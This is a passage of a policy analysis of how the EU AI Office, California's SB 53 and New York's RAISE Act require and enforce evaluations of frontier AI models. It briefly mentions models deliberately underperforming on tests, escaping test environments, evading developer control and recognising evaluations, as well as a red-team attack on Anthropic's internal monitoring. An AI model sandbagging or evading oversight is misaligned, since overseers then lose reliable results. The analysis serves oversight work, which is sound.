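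Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap would be €600 million. The same cap applies to breaking the Act's main rules, refusing access to a model, ignoring an information request, and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Article 101 sets no lower cap for failures over information and access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. He may have been thinking of the rules for AI systems, for which Mondaq reports the same two figures.

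The Commission can impose any of these fines only if it shows that the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company's lawyers can answer a request on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

### What makes an answer incomplete

Suppose the AI Office asks the developer of the invented cyber test for "the results of all cyber evaluations of the released model", and the developer replies that the model solved 15% of the tasks. That answer is correct and arguably complete, because the request didn't mention safeguards or the number of attempts. The Commission could still call it misleading, but would have to argue about what a reasonable reader would have understood and whether the company was at least negligent.

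Suppose the Commission requests the score with and without safeguards, the number of attempts at each task, and the date the company set its threshold. If the reply omits any of these, it is incomplete, and an official can show this by comparing it with the request. The Commission therefore needs technical expertise mainly to write the request, and if the request is well written, a lawyer can handle much of the enforcement.

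Article 91 can be read to allow requests this detailed. The information has to be necessary for assessing compliance, and Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The Office can reasonably argue that it can't judge whether evaluations meet that standard without knowing the harness, the prompts and the scoring rules. Abandoned runs are also relevant to whether a company reported its results fairly, though it might object to handing over every one.

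The article doesn't limit the number of requests either. The Office could first request a numbered list of all runs, then request the transcripts of 59 it had picked at random. This would largely fix the Code's sampling rule, which lets the company draw five.

The Act sets no standard deadline for replies, so the Commission chooses one for each request and can extend it if the company gives good reasons. This lets the deadline match the size of the request, but a company under suspicion has an incentive to ask for more time.

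### The requests of August 2026

Sources disagree about when the first requests went out. Mondaq gives 29 August, but two news reports of them appeared on 26 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed that the Commission used its new powers that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cited a Commission spokesman.

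The best-supported date for the first requests is Monday 24 August, given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

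Many reports also merged two different sets of requests. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. According to Mondaq, these were companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. The safety requests went to an undisclosed number of developers, including some of the most advanced. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they covered four subjects:

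- how developers protect their models, through cybersecurity and physical security, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions suit an authority that is still building its expertise. An official can learn a lot about external evaluation from a contract, a list of the access granted and the dates of the test. The question about recommendations is especially useful because the company must say which advice it rejected and why, and the outside evaluator can contradict the company's account. But none of the public accounts mentions a demand for scores, harnesses or transcripts. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, and those may have gone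 further.

Article 91 obliges model providers to supply the information the AI Office requests, even though the Office titled the document "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company does not have to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. Euractiv nevertheless describes a lenient procedure in which the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine only if it doesn't answer the second.

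It is unclear how many leading developers received the safety questions. In August Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent them to every provider, because it was already in very close dialogue with some. In November she said they had gone to all the main AI companies, as DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. If some developers avoided a formal request by talking to the Commission informally, it could be harder to fine them for misleading information. The fine clearly applies to a reply under Article 91, but a company could dispute whether it covers a remark in a meeting.

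Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, and the two companies' names became public only in October, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

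### What came back

By 9 November all the companies had replied to the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the answers, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists. Chinese firms were among those that replied, according to Arab48's report of 11 October. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during their tests.

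A spokesperson told Bloomberg that in early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and had taken no step beyond information requests. *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*, which relays the Bloomberg story, adds that the Commission reportedly plans formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps in January. These statements confirm that the companies replied but don't show whether the replies were any good.

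By then more than three months had passed since the first requests, but EU enforcement is often slow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. The same could happen under the AI Act, provided the AI Office tells companies which answers were inadequate.

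### What the Commission can demand when it tests a model

Article 92 mentions access through APIs (interfaces that let software send requests to a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which was adopted on 20 July and took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

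The regulation lets the Commission demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. This can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. With the weights, experts could train the model further to remove its refusals and then test what it can do. They could also examine its internal workings for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, which is very hard to detect from its answers alone.

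The Commission must specify the access it wants in a formal decision, including the technical means and the time limit. It can also set minimum speeds, which could decide whether a test is possible. Suppose experts want to run the forty cyber tasks ten times each, and each run takes 500 requests to the model, for a total of 200,000. The test would take more than four and a half months at one request a minute, but less than a day and a half at 100 a minute. The regulation also bars developers from imposing technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, so the Commission could still argue against a slow limit if its decision set no minimum speed.

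The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record the tests, as far as this is necessary to protect their integrity and confidentiality. If the developer could read the questions, it could train its next model on them, and a test set that took a year to build would become much less useful. It could also adjust the model during the test.

Switching off the logs has drawbacks. Unless the Commission runs the model on its own machines, it has to trust the company to have turned off all logging. The experts must also keep complete transcripts, because nobody else will have a record if the company disputes the result. Logs also help a company notice when a model breaks out of its test environment, so in a test of hacking ability the experts would have to take over that monitoring.

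The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if it sees an apparent breach of the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. This partly makes up for a weakness of the Code of Practice, under which the model report may arrive on the day of release. To use the power in time, however, the AI Office would need to suspect a problem before it had read the report.

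### Who does the testing

The Commission can choose its experts in three ways. It can publish a call for applications, which it may also use to build a standing list for later selections. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or it can hire experts through public procurement. The standing list and the panel should save time, since a new call could take months while a worrying model remains on the market.

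An expert must be independent of AI developers. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert had a contract with the developer under evaluation, or with any other, in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission must also consider any earlier evaluations the expert did for it, although the regulation doesn't specify whether these count for or against the expert.

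Developers can object to an expert by submitting reasons. The Commission may dismiss the expert if those reasons "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high bar is probably sensible, since a company could otherwise delay an evaluation by objecting to every expert.

### What critics of the draft asked for

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The draft gave developers at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version gives them at least 21. The response can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence.

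The Future of Life Institute pushed in the other direction. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the access powers, the rule on logging and the interim measures, then made seven sets of recommendations, few of which the Commission adopted.

| What Uuk asked for | What the final regulation does |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests | Requires a declaration from every expert |
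| The Commission dismisses experts who lose their independence | Allows dismissal but doesn't require it |
| Experts can't work for a developer for 12 months after an evaluation | Contains no such rule |
| Interim measures explicitly cover models already on sale, and remain possible after proceedings open | Covers only the period before proceedings and doesn't mention models already on sale |
| Complainants' identities are confidential by default | Protects confidential information in general, with no specific rule on identities |
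| Clear rules for periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies | Mentions such penalties but gives no grounds or amounts |
| The Commission publishes summaries of its evaluations and hears from civil society | Contains neither rule |
| Evaluations last long enough for the model's complexity and risk | Leaves their length to the Commission |
| Experts can test versions with and without safeguards | Doesn't mention versions, though employee-level access may cover both |

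The most serious gap is the lack of a rule on later employment. An expert who hopes to join a developer has a reason to evaluate its models leniently, and checking the expert's past contracts won't reveal this. Under the regulation, a developer's outside lawyers and technical advisers who see confidential case files must tell the Commission if they take a job with that developer or a competitor within three years, but the Commission's own evaluators have no such duty.

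Uuk accepts that a strict rule on industry ties would make evaluators harder to find, because few people can test these models and many of them have worked for a developer or would like to. He notes that the EU's medicines agency looks back three years for industry jobs and the EU's food safety authority requires declarations covering five years. But he proposed ignoring past ties to AI developers until August 2028, so that people could move from the companies into public evaluation, and tightening the rules after that. The final 12-month look-back is also somewhat flexible, since it excludes nobody automatically.

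The lack of a duty to publish matters more for an authority unsure of its own judgement. If the AI Office tested a model badly, outside researchers could point out the mistake only if they knew how it had run the test. A published summary could leave out the test questions and still give the number of tasks, the experts' level of access and the effort they put into elicitation.

Uuk's request for versions without safeguards may not matter much, because if a developer's own staff can use such a version, the Commission can demand the same access. A safeguard that blocked every question about malware would also arguably be one of the "constraints" that a developer must not impose on evaluations of a model's abilities. Still, a clear sentence in the regulation would have prevented a dispute.

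### Forty people and a panel

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament and added that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is far more expertise than BIS could have counted on for its questionnaire. The cybersecurity expertise matches the subject of the summer's incidents but is less useful for a biology test.

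The unit's forty people could manage to read companies' evaluation reports, but rerunning even a tenth of the evaluations would be much harder. As a rough calculation, suppose ten companies each send reports on three models a year, with twenty evaluations in each report. The unit would have 600 evaluations to read, or 15 per person, along with at least 3,000 sample transcripts. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. At that rate, rerunning 60 evaluations would keep five or six teams busy all year.

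The Office also supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models and those within the largest online platforms. Christoph considers it significantly under-resourced, citing a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. He thinks qualified independent evaluators are in even shorter supply.

The Office can get help from outside. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, and has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models. The whistleblower tool follows a request from the chairs who led the drafting of the Code. These channels could be very useful to officials who can't find the flaw in an evaluation themselves, because an employee may tell them that the company left out a bad result.

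The scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to send a developer an information request, if it gives good reasons and needs the information for its own work. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair Nicolas Moës, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is also a member.

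Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Office followed the panel's advice when its first requests asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. This is a good use of outside experts, who can improve a question in an afternoon but are less suited to running a test that takes a month.

### What the contractors do

For longer work, the Commission has sought contractors through a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots.

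One winner, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, contribute threat modelling, specialist knowledge of CBRN weapons and evaluation engineering. FAR.AI will also test models as a subcontractor on another lot, on harmful manipulation. The European Commission has said that the tender includes a lot on evaluating the safety and security of AI agents.

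If the average lot also ran for three years, it would have about €500,000 a year. That would pay for a few specialists and some computing, but not for a thorough test of every important model.

FAR.AI and its partners will do four kinds of work for the AI Office:

- They will model the risks, describing how someone might misuse a model and proposing thresholds.
- They will develop evaluation tools and help shape standard procedures for reporting these risks.
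- They will test models, including how far AI could help people who want to build such weapons.
- They will brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

The briefings on elicitation could help with the hardest part of the Code, because a lawyer could ask why a developer didn't use a technique the contractors had recently described. Standard reporting procedures would make it easier to compare companies.

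The contractors' tests will be most useful if the questions stay private. The Commission could then put the same questions to every company's model, which neither the Code nor China's filing system provides for. Keeping the questions private is easier if the Commission can run a model away from the developer's computers. The Commission's planned secure test facilities will have to provide a lot of computing power for this, and very good security, because anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model.

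### Does outsourcing make the tests more independent?

The contractors are more independent of the developers than the external evaluators that companies hire under the Code. The Commission chooses and pays the contractors, and a developer can't stop them from reporting a bad result to the Commission. They also don't have to stay on good terms with a developer to keep their access, at least while they work for the Commission, because a developer that refuses access under Article 92 risks a fine.

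The independence of the Commission's outside experts has limits. The field is small, and an organisation that tests models for the Commission this year may want a grant, contract or early access from a developer next year. The 12-month look-back applies to experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model under Article 92. It doesn't automatically cover a contractor that only builds a test or proposes a threshold, although the choice of test or threshold can affect the result just as much.

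The Commission also becomes dependent on its contractors. If the same consortium models the risk, suggests the threshold, builds and runs the test, and explains the results to officials, an early mistake could go unnoticed to the end. An official who can't judge OpenAI's elicitation will also struggle to judge FAR.AI's. A contractor may also have an interest in finding alarming results, because they make the next contract easier to justify. When the contract ends after three years, much of the knowledge may leave with the people who did the work.

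Relying on a contractor is still better than relying on developers, because the contractor doesn't lose money when a release is delayed. Two parties with different interests are also less likely to omit the same thing. If a developer reports 15% and a contractor gets 50% on similar tasks, even a non-specialist can see that the difference needs explaining.

Some of the forty people in the safety unit must spend enough time on the contractors' work to know when to reject it, though they don't need to build every test themselves. The Commission could also ask the scientific panel to review each test before anyone uses it, and pay a second organisation to repeat a sample of the runs. That would use part of a small budget, and it might be hard to find a second organisation that doesn't already work with the original contractor, because the field is so small.

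## California and New York: reporting against the developer's own framework

The EU's AI Office can have outsiders test a model when it doubts a developer's answer. California and New York use a method that needs much less technical skill. They make large developers publish their own safety rules, and the state can seek a fine if a developer breaks them.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties related to testing apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million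 in the previous calendar year.

The act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. It does not include harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess.

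A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Four of them bear directly on evaluations:

- how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it applies safeguards based on the results;
- how it reviews the results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
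- how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

The other six are industry standards, updates to the framework, the security of model weights, safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

A company has to explain how it sets thresholds, but it can set them at any level and choose any test. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state explicitly requires specific tests.

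A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which it involved third-party evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. It can put all of this in the system card.

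The developer of the invented cyber test could comply by publishing its 15% sentence and adding, "No third-party evaluators were involved." If it had hired an evaluator, it wouldn't have to name the evaluator or describe its access to the model. The act encourages, but doesn't require, developers to follow industry best practice in these reports, so a company may ignore a reporting standard such as STREAM. This is odd, because the legislature's stated reason for the act was that some developers' reports were inadequate and the state needed "standardized" and "objective reporting".

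### Who can sue, and for what

A large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The violations are failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report a safety incident, making a banned false statement, and breaking its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so a researcher or rival company that spots a false claim has to persuade that office to act.

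No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one could break the first rule without a penalty under the act.

The ban doesn't cover statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement could still break the law. The Attorney General might argue that the 15% sentence is misleading because it omits the safeguards. SB 53, unlike the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, doesn't require proof that the company's staff knew they were giving a false impression.

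A single $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine developers up to 3%. The bad publicity from a lawsuit might worry a company more than a $1 million fine.

SB 53 also doesn't expressly empower any state office to test a model or demand the records behind a report, so the Attorney General would have to rely on other laws or get the records during a lawsuit. Whistleblowers could help. The act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, add that an older California law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53. An engineer could tell the Attorney General that the safeguards were on during the test, which the 15% sentence doesn't disclose.

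### "Appropriate testing" against a named test

Suppose a developer's framework has one sentence on cyber risk: "We conduct appropriate testing before release and apply safeguards as needed." The developer tests a version from three weeks before the final one, with the safeguards on and one try at each task. That version scores 15%, and the developer releases the final model.

To win a case, the Attorney General would have to prove that the testing was not appropriate. That would probably require an expert witness, and the company could hire its own expert to disagree.

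A more exact framework might read: "Before release, we run our 40-task cyber test on the final version, with safeguards off and ten tries at each task. If the model solves 20% or more, we do not release it until an outside team has tried and failed to get around its safeguards." By running the same test as before, the company would break this promise in three ways, and its own test log would be enough to prove all three. The model might also solve half the tasks under the promised conditions, in which case the company should have called in the outside team.

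The company with the specific framework told the public more and took on more legal risk. It could have run the same poor test under a vague framework and been fairly safe. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to write "appropriate testing", and SB 53 does little to discourage this. A framework that omitted thresholds would break the law, but a paragraph about how the company "considers a range of evidence" might be enough to comply.

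A company can also change an exact promise. After making a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a model scores 22% on 1 March, above the company's threshold. The company raises the threshold to 25% on 2 March, releases the model on 3 March and publishes the new framework on 1 April. The public then learns of the change four weeks after the release. The Attorney General could argue that the old threshold still applied on 3 March, but the act is unclear on this point. The EU Code is stricter because a signatory must complete its framework at least two weeks before a release.

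### How exact are developers' frameworks?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what twelve companies had committed to in the frameworks they published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers worked at SaferAI, now one of the AI Office's contractors. They graded each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company or regulator can check any grade it doubts.

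Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining the maximum risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing major decisions such as pausing development. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

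Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where this composite company would score 75% and the median was 20%. The composite would score only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, so a developer that wants to write better thresholds can't rely on copying a competitor's.

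The percentages need careful interpretation. A young industry will look bad beside nuclear power, and the criteria build on a risk management framework that one of the researchers had helped to write. The researchers graded companies' documents rather than their practices, so a company that tests thoroughly but describes its tests poorly would get a low score. They also mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. The study came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show how companies write their frameworks once a broken promise can cost them money.

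The wording matters for this legal method, though, because the Attorney General can enforce only what the company wrote. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks worked better for helping a company improve itself than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under SB 53. In the cyber example, the three broken promises might count as three violations or one.

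The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. SB 53 addresses this by requiring companies to publicly justify every material change.

### Why let developers write the rules?

Fixed rules become outdated, as China's unchanged pass marks show, and a developer can replace its own test much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

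Even the one technical number in SB 53, the threshold of 10^26 operations, will need updating. The California Department of Technology has to review the act's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and took public comments until June 2026. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies. Stelling and colleagues could grade the twelve frameworks because they are public. They note that when one company makes a specific commitment, it becomes harder for competitors to claim that the commitment is impractical. Even an official with no technical training can ask a company why it won't make a commitment that its rival has already made.

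These are good reasons not to write a particular test into law, but they don't justify requiring only "appropriate testing". A state could let the developer choose the test and threshold but require it to disclose both, along with the test conditions. If the test became too easy, the developer would name a harder one and explain the switch. Comparisons between developers would also be more useful, because readers would know what test, conditions and threshold each one used.

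### New York's amended RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it, required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and to state their requirements specifically enough for others to tell readily whether the developers had followed them. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* presents both duties as part of the final law, but the amended text no longer contains them.

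Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought the act closer to SB 53 and removed the clause that would have made the developers' own promises specific, probably the most useful sentence in the bill for an office without technical staff.

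The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53 and requires frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. Gluck suspects that replacing California's "approaches" with "handles" makes no practical difference, but "in detail" may matter more. Kodama and Chen of METR read the act as requiring more detailed frameworks than SB 53. The Attorney General could cite that phrase to challenge a one-sentence promise, though a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

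The two acts differ more in their administration.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
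| Deadline for most critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Registration | None | Required of large developers, with renewal at least every two years |
| Maximum fine in a suit by the Attorney General | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |

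For evaluations, the biggest difference is that New York can add disclosure requirements without passing another law. California's Office of Emergency Services has express power to make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reports. The New York office can make rules to carry out the whole act, and it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. One example in the act is requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office.

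"May consider" is an odd way to grant a power, and a developer could argue that it lets the office consider a requirement but not impose one. Still, combined with the general power to make rules, the clause probably lets the office require every transparency report to state the model version, the safeguards and the number of tries. The office could use the same powers to adopt all eleven demands of the model request. It could also revive the dropped clause on specificity, although a company might object that the legislature had removed it deliberately.

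### Who will do the work

New York's office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Marc Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance and used to run compliance at an AI security company. That background suits him to check whether companies keep their promises, but DIGIT will need other people to decide what the companies should promise.

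Some technical help should come from a new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Its $55 million in donations and capital is separate from DIGIT's budget. Large developers will pay DIGIT's running costs in proportional shares, so the office should be able to hire specialists without competing for tax money. But the act doesn't give the centre any right of access to models, so it may have to ask developers for anything beyond what ordinary users get.

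On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, which was still hiring at the time, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James's office has also publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers, which may partly make up for the act's lack of whistleblower protection.

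DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. They must give their names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but nothing about their models or tests. A company that doesn't register, or doesn't correct false information, can be fined $1,000 a day. The fine is trivial for companies this large, but registration at least gives DIGIT a person to call with questions.

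National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that, under guidance from DIGIT's department, summaries of risk from internal use are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

California's developers already send their summaries and incident reports to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services. Its staff probably know more about cyberattacks than about biology tests. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much information developers include in them.

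Both states also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy.

### What the public sees, and what only the state sees

Both states require developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports, but the states keep internal-use summaries and incident reports out of public records. The EU does roughly the reverse for released models, since the detailed report goes to the AI Office and the public may get only a summary.

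Companies can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve the redaction. The hypothetical developer could black out the number of tries and explain that it had removed "proprietary evaluation methods". Readers would know that something was missing, but not that it was a number they needed to understand the score.

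Some of this secrecy is necessary to protect things like hazardous details and test questions. But it is hard to see how an attacker or competitor could exploit the number of tries, the state of the safeguards during the test, or the date the company set its threshold. A state could list a few such facts that companies may never redact. For the rest, DIGIT could use its rule-making power to ask for unredacted copies, but SB 53 doesn't expressly give California's officials a right to see them.

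Outsiders can't point out what is missing from a confidential summary, so sharing the summaries with better-equipped agencies would help. New York's office may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's sharing provision mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports but not the summaries. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. One state's specialist could then review reports for several states.

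### Exact questions about internal models

A company can use a powerful model in-house for months before releasing it, or never release it. Neither state requires a transparency report for such a model until outsiders get access. The quarterly summaries are meant to cover this internal use. Both acts go further here than the EU Code, which provides only for a high-level description of internal models in another model's report.

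But both acts ask only for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, without specifying what it should contain. A developer could write, "We assessed the risk from our internal use of models this quarter and judged it to be low."

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four groups of questions that would get a better answer. The questions cover models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use the same model.

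- **Capabilities:** How are the internal models related to the released ones, and where are they much stronger? How do they score on a few benchmarks of AI research? What share of the computing power for running models in-house do they use?
- **Usage:** What tasks do they do? Do they usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review?
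- **Safeguards:** How does the company monitor the models, and how has it tried to defeat its own monitoring? How do the models do on tests of misaligned behaviour, including tests of whether they recognise an evaluation?
- **Governance:** Which uses are forbidden, roughly how many employees have access, and what will the company do if a model behaves worryingly?

The usage questions would suit an office like DIGIT best. Suppose a company reports that human experts reviewed 80% of changes to its training process last quarter, and that its models typically worked for two hours without steering. This quarter the figures are 30% and two days. An official can see that people are supervising the models much less, and ask why, without understanding the training process. The official would have missed the change if the company had only submitted a summary each quarter rating the risk "low".

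Benchmark scores are harder to use because they depend on the harness and the number of tries. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that complex tests of this kind are difficult to run reliably and that the best models may soon score near the top. They suggest new scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

They expect companies to worry about revealing secrets, and would let companies publish only general answers while giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties. A company might tell the public that its models help write code, but tell DIGIT which parts of the training process the models can change. Information about how a new model relates to earlier ones could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Some figures might have to stay confidential, because news that a company had shifted much of its computing power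 to internal AI research could push its competitors to do the same. Companies may also fear that their practices will alarm a regulator, but a state can hardly accept that as a reason to withhold information.

The answers would still come from the developer, so the question about attempts to defeat its own monitoring is especially useful. Charnock and colleagues mention David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If a company reports an exercise like this, an official can ask for the tester's findings, and it is also useful for the official to know if the company reports none.

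DIGIT could probably make these questions compulsory under its power to add reporting requirements. California would need a new law to do the same, but its Office of Emergency Services could add the questions to its submission form as optional headings. Most large developers will have to report to both states, and a company that has written detailed answers for New York would find it hard to justify sending California a single sentence.

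## Independent auditors: the Illinois and California laws

Illinois has copied most of California's SB 53, including the safety framework that each developer writes for itself. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, so it won't rely only on an Attorney General to notice when a developer doesn't follow its framework. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require this. In September 2026, California passed two laws that set rules for auditors but don't require developers to hire one.

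### What the Illinois auditor examines

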